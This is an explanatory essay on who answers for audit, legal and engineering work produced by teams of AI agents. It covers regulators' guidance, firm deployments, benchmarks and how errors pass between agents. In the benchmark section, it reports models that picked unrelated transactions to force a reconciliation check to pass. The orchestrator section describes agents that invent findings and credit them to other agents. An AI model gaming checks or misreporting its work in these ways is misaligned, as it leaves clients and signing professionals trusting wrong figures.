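# Accountability for Professional Work Produced by Teams of AI Agents

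## Professional sign-off and what agent teams change

Professional accountability is the set of rules under which a licensed person answers for work that clients, courts and the public cannot easily judge. A lawyer signs a court filing, an auditor signs an opinion on a company's accounts, and an engineer seals the drawings for a bridge. Other people have usually done much of the work, but the signature makes one person answerable for all of it. Firms in these professions have begun to give parts of the work to AI agents, including teams of agents that pass work to one another. An agent can do much of a junior's work, but it cannot be struck off a professional register, sued or questioned under oath.

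### Licence, supervision and signature

Professional sign-off starts with a licence, which a court, a state or a professional body grants to people who have passed its examinations and can later revoke. The law reserves certain acts for licence holders, such as representing a client in court, giving the audit opinion that company law requires, and certifying structural drawings. In many places, an unlicensed person who does reserved work commits an offence, even if the work is good.

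Few licence holders do all of their work alone. Paralegals, trainee auditors and junior engineers search, calculate and draft, and the rules allow this so long as a licence holder supervises them. The supervisor does not have to redo every task. A partner learns which trainee is careful, asks her why she read a clause as she did, and checks more closely the work of the one who guesses. Trainees also need less supervision because they have careers to protect.

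A licence holder who signs off on finished work takes responsibility for it and vouches for it to people who never saw how it was produced. How much the professional must have done beforehand varies. An engineer, for instance, must have had "responsible charge" of the work, meaning direct control and personal supervision, before sealing it.

Agents fit badly into the middle of this chain. In *Who supervises the system?*, Meyers and Adler (2026), who work at a large American law firm, write that an agentic system "has no license to lose or judgment to train". The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states follow, partly anticipated this change. In 2012 it retitled its rule on supervising "nonlawyer assistants" to cover "nonlawyer assistance", and its comments included services that technology provides. But Meyers and Adler argue that the rules still don't directly address software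 that chooses its own next steps. A lawyer who used to check an answer now has to supervise a series of delegated decisions, most of which she never sees.

### Sanctions, discipline and civil claims

One mistake can lead to three separate proceedings, each with its own complainant and its own test.

Court sanctions protect the court, so they fall mainly on lawyers. The judge can start the process, or the opposing side can ask for it. The judge then decides whether the lawyer broke a duty to the court, for example by signing a filing without reasonable inquiry into whether the cases it cites exist. Nobody has to show that the client lost money. The judge may fine the lawyer, make her pay the other side's costs, or strike out the filing.

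The licensing body or regulator imposes professional discipline, often after a client or a judge complains. It has to prove a breach of the profession's rules, such as those on competence or supervision. It does not have to show that the client suffered a loss, though a loss may affect the penalty, which ranges from a reprimand to permanent loss of the license to practice.

The client, or sometimes an outsider who was entitled to rely on the work, can bring a civil claim. A claimant in negligence must show that the professional owed a duty, that the work fell below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner, and that this failure caused a loss. The remedy is money, usually paid by the firm's professional indemnity insurer.

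The tests can give different results. A lawyer can lose her licence for careless work that harmed nobody, even though she owes no damages. A client may also suffer a real loss and have no one to recover it from, because the professional did everything the standard demands.

### The parts of an agent team

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, provides the clearest professional vocabulary for such systems. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) distinguishes agentic systems by their ability to pursue a goal without step-by-step human instruction.

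An agent team is several agents, or one model in several roles, that together produce one result. The FRC explains that a single model often plays every role in turn, with a different prompt each time. An organisation chart of five agents may therefore describe one model with five sets of instructions, which matters when one of the five is meant to catch the others' mistakes.

The orchestrator is the agent that interprets the goal, divides the work and combines the results. Some firms fix the work programme in advance and have the orchestrator only run it, while others let it design the programme, which is more flexible but riskier. If the orchestrator leaves something out when it interprets the goal, the omission can carry through to all the later work.

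A critic agent checks another agent's output. The FRC accepts that a model can meaningfully review its own text if the review prompt sets different priorities from the writing prompt, and adds that a different model may catch what the first one missed.

A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes the input of another agent or a person. A control point is a defined moment when a person must review, authorise or redirect the team. It may come when an intermediate result is ready, before the system takes a certain action, or after a set time. The FRC uses "review" only for a person's check of the final output and "oversight" for what a person does at control points along the way, so a firm that checks only final outputs has no oversight.

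### An example: 400 leases

Suppose a retailer rents 400 shops and asks a professional firm for a memo on what it owes under the leases. At an hour per lease, one person would need ten working weeks. The firm gives the job to a team of agents instead. An orchestrator divides the work, an extractor pulls the rent, end date and other terms from each lease, a calculator works out the sums, a writer drafts the memo, and a critic checks it. Then a professional signs it. Even this simple chain has five handoffs, counting the last one from the critic to the professional.

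Now suppose lease 212 has an amendment, scanned as a separate file, that raised the rent from £120,000 to £150,000 a year with eight years still to run. The extractor reads only the original lease. The calculator multiplies correctly and returns £960,000, but the true figure is £1.2 million. The critic compares the memo with the extractor's table, finds that they match and passes it. The professional checks a random sample of twenty leases against the files, so she has a 5 per cent chance of opening lease 212. She doesn't open it, and she signs a memo that understates the rent by £240,000.

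The signer could be a lawyer advising on a purchase or an accountant measuring lease liabilities. An engineer's version would contain load calculations instead of rents. If the retailer loses money by budgeting on the wrong figure, it may have a civil claim. A regulator might ask how the firm supervised the work. A court would consider the memo only if someone submitted it.

Work can fail even when the output is correct. In a smaller example from the FRC, an auditor uses a tool to find and summarise any leases within a set of contracts, and the tool does so correctly. The auditor mistakes its output for a summary of the whole contracts, looks no further, and misses other obligations that belonged in the accounts. Because no agent made an error, responsibility is easy to place here, but it is harder to place in the case of Lease 212.

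### Four kinds of accountability gap

Writers on AI use "accountability gap" for several different problems. The four categories below are this reference's own and do not come from any statute or earlier author.

1. Nobody owes the duty. The firm sells the lease review as a software service, the memo goes from the critic straight to the retailer, and no rule obliges a licensed person to check it.
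2. The person who owes the duty cannot fulfil it. A professional must sign, but she has two days for 400 leases and no way to see which files the extractor opened.
3. Fault cannot be proved. The firm kept the memo and nothing else, and the retailer cannot show what went wrong or that a competent check would have caught it.
4. Nobody can pay. The retailer wins in court, but the firm is insolvent, its insurer has excluded losses from AI, and the contract with the vendor that supplied the agents caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees.

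The cases are treated separately because their remedies differ. A new licensing rule can close the first gap without changing the other three. Better records help with the third but not the fourth.

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility that might be missing: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent future harm). The four cases here are instead based on where a client with a bad memo gets stuck when trying to hold someone accountable.

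*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of applications built on language models and reports that deployments routinely lack a named accountable actor, a traceable record of how an output arose, and a defined route to redress. It also warns against treating accountability as a synonym for liability, because a person can be liable to pay without anyone having established what happened. The review covers hospitals, banks and public offices as well as the licensed professions. Where the law requires a signature, the named actor is the only one of the three that is rarely missing.

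### The regulators' answer and its critics

Regulators tie accountability to that signature. The FRC's guidance of March 2026, the first on such tools from any audit regulator, stressed that the law of responsibility had not changed. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the human auditor is always accountable, as are the firms and the "Responsible Individuals" authorised to sign audit reports. The Financial Conduct Authority has likewise reminded firms using agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). In the United States, Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that the Florida Bar has proposed barring agents from some work, including depositions, the negotiation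 of claims and anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgment.

This rule is sensible because a client knows whom to approach, a firm cannot shed a duty by buying software, and a person who will answer for a memo has a reason to refuse to sign a doubtful one. For work that needs a signature, the rule closes the first gap but does much less to close the second. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, that current agent systems give users almost no means of checking what they are told to check, and that long reliance on automation wears down the skill a checker needs. Their position paper draws on research into automation in general, so it gives a reason to test whether these problems affect professionals who sign off on agents' work, but does not show that they do.

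Three older ideas explain why naming a responsible person might not be enough. They are often run together, although they make different claims.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem of "many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected two customary answers, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the group as a whole, because both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask of each person whether her act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether she acted knowingly and freely. Each question allows different excuses, some stronger than others.

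Sign-off closely resembles the hierarchical answer that Thompson rejected. His questions, applied to lease 212, point to more people than the signer. She helped cause the loss, since the memo would not have gone out without her, and her ignorance excuses her only to the extent that she had good reasons for not checking. But a partner set the two-day timetable, a technical team approved the tool without trying it on amended leases, and someone uploaded the amendments as loose files. If only the signer is disciplined, these others may never be held to account.

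Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, thinks that agents make it harder to assign responsibility. A human chain of command determines who is ultimately accountable, whereas an orchestrator has nominal authority but can see little of how the other agents reason, and those agents control the work without knowing its context. He concludes that neither the orchestrator nor the other agents bear clear responsibility. The paper presents no data, and its conclusion matters less for the professions than it first appears, because software cannot bear legal responsibility and a human chain of command still oversees it. The damage is to the evidence of what passed at each handoff, which the people in that chain need when they dispute who was at fault.

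The "responsibility gap" is a claim about control. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that we may justly hold a person responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can use them to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual sets out what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control and takes responsibility. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. This division fails when a machine goes on learning in use. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this and the building's operator did not choose it, so on his view nobody had enough control to be justly blamed.

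Matthias wrote in a footnote that it would be "trivial" to have a human expert verify each of the machine's results and assume responsibility, but he dismissed this solution because if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. Professional sign-off is this solution, and the experts do exist. His objection still applies because of cost, since he also counts supervision as impossible when it is impossible "for economic reasons". A professional who reads all 400 leases has full control of the memo, but the firm has saved very little by using agents.

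His argument fits agent teams less well in two other ways. First, its main examples are machines that rewrite their own rules while in use, whereas the model behind an agent team commonly stays fixed during a job, even if its output is hard to predict. Second, Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law has long separated them. An employer, for example, is liable for an employee's negligence without having controlled the particular act. A regulator can therefore assign the duty to the signer without contradicting Matthias, though he would dispute whether it is just to punish her for an error she had no real means of finding.

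The third idea, the moral crumple zone, concerns that sort of injustice. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person who had limited control over an automated system can be blamed for a failure. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system.

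Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the story blamed only them and left out the designers of the control room and the managers who had left a recurring fault in the pipes unrepaired.

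The operators had minutes, amid blaring alarms, but a signing professional has days and can decline to sign. She is also paid to stand behind the work. Whether she is a crumple zone therefore depends on what she could have done about lease 212. If the amendment was in a folder she had time to open, she is to blame in the ordinary way. If the system showed her only the extractor's table, and her firm priced the job on the assumption that she would look at nothing else, her signature shields the firm's managers and the vendor from questions they ought to answer.

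## Where agent teams are used and how reliable they are

Whether a signing professional could have caught an error depends partly on how her firm set up its agents. The largest audit firms have described their arrangements in the most detail. Jones and Highley (2026), in *AI*, report that the "Big 6" have built AI into a range of audit work, while much of the wider market is still weighing the costs and the regulatory risk. Firms often use one product name for a system they have announced, a pilot, and a tool their staff use every day, so readers can't tell from the name alone which stage a system has reached.

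### KPMG: from single agents to an orchestrator

KPMG put its first agents into Clara, its global audit platform, in 2025. KPMG (2025) listed tasks such as expense vouching (checking recorded expenses against invoices and receipts) and searching for debts that a company has left out of its accounts. Thomas Mackenzie, who runs the firm's audit technology in the United States, told the journalist Zaki that the expense agent picks the expenses to test, reads the supporting documents, extracts the dates and amounts, compares them with the recorded expenses and produces the workpaper (the auditor's written record of a test). He said a person then reviews the outcome.

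In this first arrangement, people passed work from one agent to the next, so every handoff was a control point. According to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal article reposted in *Audit Frms Substitute AI for Humans* (Elam, 2026), an auditor gave an agent a discrete task, evaluated the result and moved it on to the next agent.

Orchestration agents take over that job, choosing which agent suits a task and launching the next steps, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026). KPMG planned to pilot them from the summer of 2026 on audits of physical assets, such as equipment and warehouses, and on tests of how companies record revenue. One orchestrator might manage more than twenty agents. Going Concern's *KPMG Plans to Hand Routine Testing Off to AI* quotes the firm's timetable, under which no human team will carry out routine testing within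 two to three years, though people will still review it, assess risks and work on collecting data. A reader of that accounting news site objected in a comment, "All testing is routine, until you find a problem." The objection is a good one, because a trainee who checks expenses against invoices by hand may notice that three invoices from different suppliers share a typeface, even though nobody asked her to look for it.

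KPMG also tried agents on a whole audit. In Project Exponential, more than 100 agents worked through the accounts of one company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies listed in London, while KPMG's staff did the normal audit. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants built the system in four months and ran it. They set the agents' objectives, supplied material from earlier audits and checked the work throughout. They also signed off on the results, according to *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026).

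In *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans* (Ingham, 2026), Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in the UK, said that the agents' audit matched the normal one "in most cases" and that the agents asked better questions in some areas. These are the firm's own judgments about one company, and "most cases" is imprecise. Agreement with the normal audit is also limited evidence that the agents were right, because both audits could have missed the same thing. At least one agent could not match regulations with the company's documents, and an auditor had to step in. A trial of this kind provides less evidence about failures that nobody noticed.

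Burnet's best argument for the agents is that they can test every transaction, whereas auditors have usually tested a sample. This helps when the problem is one odd transaction among millions. It would not have helped with lease 212, since the extractor missed the amendment even though it covered all 400 leases.

KPMG plans to extend the trial to up to 20 larger audits before it considers wider use, and Burnet has said the technology can't yet scale to thousands of audits. KPMG is moving faster with a less ambitious product, Clara intelligence, which it launched in the United States in November 2026. This product places specialised agents inside individual audit procedures, and auditors direct and review them. The firm intends to use it in all its private-company audits from 2027, according to Umesh (2026), in *KPMG launches AI-enabled audit platform in the US*.

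Other companies supply much of the technology in KPMG's Clara. Microsoft says Clara's AI combines Microsoft's document-reading and search services with language models from OpenAI and Cohere. If an agent misreads a scanned page, the fault may lie in a component that KPMG did not build and cannot inspect.

### EY, PwC and Deloitte

EY has announced the widest rollout. In April, EY (2026) said it was embedding a multi-agent framework in Canvas, the platform on which 130,000 of its staff carry out 160,000 audit engagements in more than 150 countries and territories. It expects agents to support every audit activity by 2028. EY did not say how many of the 160,000 engagements had involved substantial work by agents, and it published no error rate.

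EY's *Agentic AI* describes a design in which the orchestrator also calls in a professional to approve important actions or review key outputs. In its example, a system takes in a client's transactions every day, reconciles them across the ledgers, flags anomalies, requests evidence from the client's systems and escalates only the items it cannot resolve. It also records every action. EY presents this as a goal to build towards, and calls a full orchestration layer the "true end game".

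The weakness of this design is that auditors see only the items the system marks "unresolved", and the system treats a confident mistake as settled. Lease 212 would never have reached the auditors, because the memo matched the extractor's table.

EY is also piloting handoffs between its agents and its clients' agents. According to the article that Elam reposted, EY's agents make a first selection of financial data and request supporting information, which the client's agents collect and return. EY's agents then prepare working papers for people to review. This saves both sides a lot of email. Companies have always had some control over what their auditors see, but in this arrangement the client's software would assemble the evidence before any auditor looked at it.

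The AI tools PwC uses in audits are narrower than the ones it plans. Scottish Financial News' *PwC expects end-to-end AI audit automation within the year* describes an assistant already in use for the stage where auditors trace how a transaction moves through a company. The assistant compares this year's documents with existing ones, drafts a work plan, and flags missing information and changes. A second tool, Evidence Match, extracts evidence and matches it against documents. By April 2026 it could process 30 types of client document, up from only basic PDFs six months earlier. PwC was extending it to testing controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors in its accounts, and was trying agents on harder questions, such as whether drug companies had recorded rebates properly.

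PwC Australia is piloting a team of AI agents with five audit clients and wants to extend the pilot to all its audit clients by 2028. The agents together assess risk, design the audit plan and test balances and controls, with auditors "in the loop" to provide context and critical analysis. Designing the plan is the most consequential of these tasks because the audit file will contain nothing about a risk the plan omits, whereas a badly tested balance may leave visible errors. PwC's stated safeguard is human oversight, and Cohn (2026), in *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight*, reports that the firm has taken care to control the technology as it expands its use.

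Deloitte has been more cautious in public. Its digital products leader, Will Bible, said in the same Wall Street Journal article that agents would change how the firm carries out tests, but that audit quality "ultimately depends on human judgment, professional skepticism and accountability". Some leaders of the four largest firms estimate that agents will contribute 20 to 30 per cent of a typical financial audit by 2029.

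### Quality assessments of internal audit

Companies also have internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to its board. In an external quality assessment, an outsider reviews whether the internal auditors do their job properly. Gaetano (2026) reported in *Cherry Hill Advisory debuts AI agent-led EQAs* that Cherry Hill Advisory, a consultancy, began offering these assessments in September 2026, using a team made up mainly of AI agents.

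The announcement came with no evidence about the service's results. Cherry Hill Advisory describes its wider range of AI-enabled audit services more traditionally, saying that experienced professionals deliver them, interpret the results and apply judgment, with technology as "an enabler". A client would want to know which description fits the assessment it is buying. The arrangement resembles the lease memo if agents read the files and score the department while a person edits the report, but it is ordinary consulting with better software if a person interviews the staff and agents only sort the documents. The assessment matters indirectly, because a board that receives a clean one has less reason to question the audits its own staff carry out.

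### Law and engineering

Legal products use the same basic design. LexisNexis said in 2025 that its Protégé assistant, which runs inside the research service Lexis+, would use four agents: an orchestrator, one for legal research, one for web searches and one for the customer's documents. Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal the same year, with a research function that plans its own searches of the Westlaw database and writes a report with citations. In both products, the lawyer asks the question and reads the result.

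Harvey and Legora, two younger companies, sell mainly to law firms and in-house legal teams. The law firm A&O Shearman announced in April 2025 that it was building agents with Harvey for antitrust filings, cybersecurity, fund formation and loan review. Legora's best-known feature is a table with a document in each row and a question in each column, which would suit the 400 leases well. The table would repeat the mistake about lease 212 if somebody had loaded the amendment as a separate row.

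These are the companies' descriptions of their own products, and reports from users are less enthusiastic. The Information's *‘Skeptical’ Lawyers Highlight Growing Pains of AI Agents* treats lawyers' doubts as an example of a wider difficulty, reporting that many corporate executives expect white-collar workers, especially those who aren't software engineers, to need time before they can use the latest tools effectively. This is evidence about how fast people adopt agents, but it doesn't settle whether the sceptics are right about the quality of the work.

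A public example in engineering is plan checking, where officials compare building plans with zoning and building codes. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California's governor announced that the city and county would use software from the company Archistar to check designs for rebuilt homes. Applicants can use it to find violations before they submit their plans, and the authorities still decide on the permits. Archistar's product combines image recognition with coded rules, so it is automated checking rather than a documented agent team. One advantage over the lease memo is that a second organisation, with its own staff and duties, examines the plans afterwards.

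### What the benchmarks measure

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether agents can finish paid work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, each with a brief, input files and the freelancer's finished product. An agent receives the brief and the input files and has to deliver the whole job. Human graders compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's score is the share of projects that pass.

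In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 per cent, or six projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3 per cent at a high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best score thus rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, and any argument that rests on the 2025 score is obsolete. In the same table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21 per cent. A firm that reads about the best score may therefore be using a system that scores about half as high, depending on which model its vendor has chosen.

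The projects lean towards video, product design, architecture and games. They include computer-aided design, which is close to some engineering work, but they say little about audit opinions or legal advice. Other benchmarks come nearer to the licensed professions, though the scores that follow are all older than the current models:

- *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations, among them lawyers, accountants and auditors, and mechanical engineers. Experienced professionals wrote tasks from their own work, and others in the same field compared a model's output with a human's without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.
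- *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 480 long tasks written by corporate lawyers, management consultants and investment banking analysts. The agents have to find their way through realistic collections of files and tools, and graders apply checklists that experts wrote. The best agent passed 24 per cent on its first attempt in January 2026.
- Penrose (2025), an accounting software company, asked in *Can LLMs Do Accounting?* whether models could close a real company's books month by month. The best models stayed close to an accountant's figures at first, but their errors built up until some balances were more than 15 per cent out. Some models also picked unrelated transactions to make the totals match, so that a check passed while the books were wrong.
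- Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. These were the 2024 versions, which answered single questions and did not run as agent teams.

Better models have since replaced the ones Penrose tested, but its result still matters, most of all for sign-off. A reviewer who uses the reconciliation to check whether the books are right learns nothing from it if an agent has forced it to balance.

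KPMG obtained an outside certificate under a standard called AIUC-1 for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's own staff to record their expertise. CFO Dive reports that the testing covered security, reliability and governance controls, and quotes a KPMG executive who said that certification does not eliminate risk. KPMG names Harvey among the other holders. The certificate shows that outsiders attacked the system and examined its controls, but it does not show how often the system will make errors in professional work, such as misreading a legal clause.

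### Why a pass rate is not an error rate

A benchmark score depends on which tasks are tested, so a score of 41.3 per cent does not mean that 58.7 per cent of agents' professional work is wrong. The two benchmarks from autumn 2025, *GDPval* and the Remote Labor Index, both counted how often a system's work was at least as good as a professional's. Their best scores were 47.6 and 2.5 per cent respectively, mostly because their tasks differed. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were longer, and many required agents to produce working three-dimensional models or edited video.

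The unit of measurement can matter just as much. Suppose an extractor reads each of the 400 leases correctly 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would score 99 per cent on a benchmark that grades each lease separately, but about 1.8 per cent (0.99 to the power of 400) on one that passes a memo only if all 400 rents are correct. Both scores would be accurate. The client's memo would contain about four wrong rents, and whether those errors matter would depend on which leases they affect.

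Some failures are also easier to see than others. The freelance projects often failed because files were corrupt, parts were missing or the work looked amateurish. A professional signing off the work would notice most of these problems and lose some time sending it back, but she would not notice a wrong figure, such as £960,000 where the correct one is £1.2 million. A pass means only that the graders thought the work at least as good as the freelancer's, and the freelancer may have made mistakes too.

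The reliability of signed work also depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If a fraction *e* of drafts contains a serious error, and reviewers catch a fraction *c* of those errors, the fraction of signed work that is wrong is *e* × (1 − *c*), assuming that corrections add no new errors. Suppose a system gets 20 per cent of drafts wrong, but the errors are obvious and reviewers catch nine in ten. Then 2 per cent of the signed work is wrong. If a better system gets only 5 per cent of drafts wrong, but the errors look right and reviewers catch only half, 2.5 per cent of the signed work is wrong. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a firm could switch to a system with a quarter of the errors and sign slightly more mistakes. Benchmarks of agents working alone measure something like *e*, for their own tasks, but not the fraction of errors that reviewers catch.

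The audit firms have been running agents beside human auditors on the same engagements and comparing the results. They could use those comparisons to count the serious errors in the agents' workpapers, how many their reviewers caught, and how many came to light only because someone had also done the test by hand. KPMG plans to hand certain tests over to agents fully in 2027. After that, it will have no human results to compare with the agents' results unless it keeps redoing some of those tests by hand.

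## How errors pass between agents

In the lease example, the extractor made the only mistake, and the later agents and the professional all worked with less evidence than it had. The extractor could have found the amendment to lease 212 because it had the folder of scanned files. The calculator got one row of a table, which didn't show which files the extractor had opened. The writer got totals, and the critic got only the memo and the table. The amendment was still in the folder when the professional signed, but she had nothing in front of her that indicated it existed.

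*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes factuality errors, which contradict the facts, from faithfulness errors, which contradict or go beyond the evidence an agent had. The memo's £960,000 is a factuality error, but the calculator and the writer were faithful to their inputs. The critic didn't help because comparing the memo with the table can reveal only faithfulness errors. It would pass this memo however many times the firm ran it.

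### How sound parts combine badly

The FRC uses the term "combination risk" for errors that come from how a system's components work together. Its guidance lists three kinds: amplification, information distortion and interface failure.

Amplification means that a small error grows as later components process it. Suppose a lease has twenty years to run, with a starting rent of £100,000 a year that rises by 2 per cent annually, and the extractor records the rise as 3 per cent. The calculator compounds the wrong rate correctly and returns a total rent of £2.69 million instead of £2.43 million. The difference is about £257,000, slightly more than the error in lease 212.

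Agents can distort information even when each one does its job. Suppose a lease lets a retailer leave in 2029 if it gives six months' notice and has paid all its rent. The agent that extracts the lease terms records "conditional break, 2029". The agent that writes the report, told to produce a page that a board can read quickly, turns this into "the retailer can leave in 2029". Each is a fair summary, but the retailer now relies on a right that it could lose by paying one quarter's rent late.

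Interface failures happen when data goes missing in transfer or when two components interpret the same content differently. If the extractor reports quarterly rents and the calculator reads them as annual, the memo will show a quarter of the annual rent the retailer owes.

The FRC's remedies include fixed rules about what each component may accept and return. These work well for the quarterly rents, where a table with a compulsory column for the payment period would prevent the mistake. A rule that the system must match every uploaded file to a lease before calculating anything could also have prevented the error with lease 212, because the stray amendment would have halted the job. Ordinary code can enforce such a rule, and it isn't prone to the same errors as a language model. Fixed rules would do little for the break clause, because nobody can list in advance every condition that a lawyer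 might write.

Lease 212 doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. It began as what the FRC calls an information quality problem, in which the source material is incomplete or badly catalogued, and the later agents passed it on unchanged. The FRC adds that once a system has a component for finding combination errors, a firm could count those errors as that component's failures. Adding a critic can therefore change how a firm classifies an error without making anyone more likely to find it.

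Testing each agent separately would not be enough either. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking components cannot replace checking the whole system, since accidents can arise from interactions between parts that all work as designed. The break clause is an example, because both agents would pass a summarising test.

### When the orchestrator goes wrong

The FRC gives an example of what could go wrong in each of the orchestrator's tasks, starting with the interpretation of the goal.

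Suppose the professional asks what the retailer owes under its leases as amended, but the orchestrator tells the extractor to take the rent from each lease, without mentioning the amendments. The extractor follows its instructions exactly, so a test of the extractor would find no fault. The memo gives exactly the same figures as in the original example, although a different agent made the mistake. The orchestrator can also reason badly when it plans the work, for instance by scheduling the calculation before the files are sorted.

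When the orchestrator combines the results, it may invent a conclusion and credit it to another agent. For example, the memo might state that the extractor found no amendments, though nobody asked it to look for any. This is worse than leaving the point out, because the reader will assume the extractor checked. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 records of agents at work and found a related error, in which models replaced missing items with plausible alternatives. A plausible but invented rent would not prompt the question that a blank cell would.

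Confidence can also grow as work passes from one agent to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents that had to estimate a probability. The later stages committed to a confident figure without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence.

The goal may drift during a long job. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so a system may compress earlier material to make room. A goal of finding "the total owed under the leases as amended" could become "the total owed under the leases" after one compression and "total rent" after the next. The FRC recommends that the system keep a separate record of the original goal and test the final output against it. The FRC bases its account on how the models work and gives no figures on how often goals drift,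 so firms would have to measure this on their own jobs.

Handoffs between organisations, such as those in EY's pilot with its clients' agents, add further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that each hold private information. It finds that agents in ordinary teams also distort a task's scope, but that the distortion gets worse when each agent holds private information. Some failures occur only in that situation, such as one agent never discovering what another can do. For example, an auditor's agent might ask for "leases" and never learn that the client's agent keeps amendments under another name.

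### The arithmetic of a twenty-step job

Suppose a job takes twenty steps, each step is right 98 per cent of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of an error-free result is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, each step would have to be right 99.74 per cent of the time.

Checks make an error-free result much more likely. If a check after each step catches 80 per cent of errors, and the system corrects them without adding new ones, the share of steps with a surviving error falls from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The chance that all 20 steps are free of errors rises to 92 per cent (0.996 to the power of 20).

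A single check at the end would also give 92 per cent if it caught 80 per cent of the errors, but it is unlikely to catch that many because by then the messages no longer contain the evidence. This loss of evidence, rather than the arithmetic, is the reason to check early. The FRC adds that a firm may have to repeat an entire workflow if it finds an error late.

These figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. In practice, errors cluster. If one blurred scan spoils several steps of the same job, more than 67 per cent of jobs will be error-free, and the rest will contain several errors each. Clustering is a bigger problem for the checks, because a check that relies on the same blurred scan will tend to fail when the step does. Such a check may catch 80 per cent of errors in testing but far fewer of this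 kind.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a general version of the result. If *n* agents work on separate subtasks and nobody checks them, the whole job fails at most *n* times as often as a single agent would. A hub that inspects every agent's output lowers this limit in proportion to the share of errors it detects. The theorem assumes that the agents' errors are independent and the hub's detection rate is roughly constant, so it gives little assurance about a problem like the blurred scan.

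### Critics with the same blind spots

Firms often respond to an unreliable check by adding another. How much the second one helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Let *q* be the share of errors that each reviewer misses, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

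*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 4 per cent of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12 per cent, and the second reviewer misses 60 per cent of the errors the first missed, instead of 20 per cent. In lease 212 the correlation would be close to 1 whatever models the firm used, because a second critic would read the same table as the first.

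Different models also make similar mistakes when they work alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, looking at how often each pair chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Every question had three wrong options, so a pair choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models, wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

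The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. It is not a value for ρ, which depends on how often both are wrong at once. The figure matters to anyone who compares two agents' results. When two extractors both misread a rent, the comparison exposes the error only if they return different amounts. If they return the same wrong amount, the comparison appears to confirm it.

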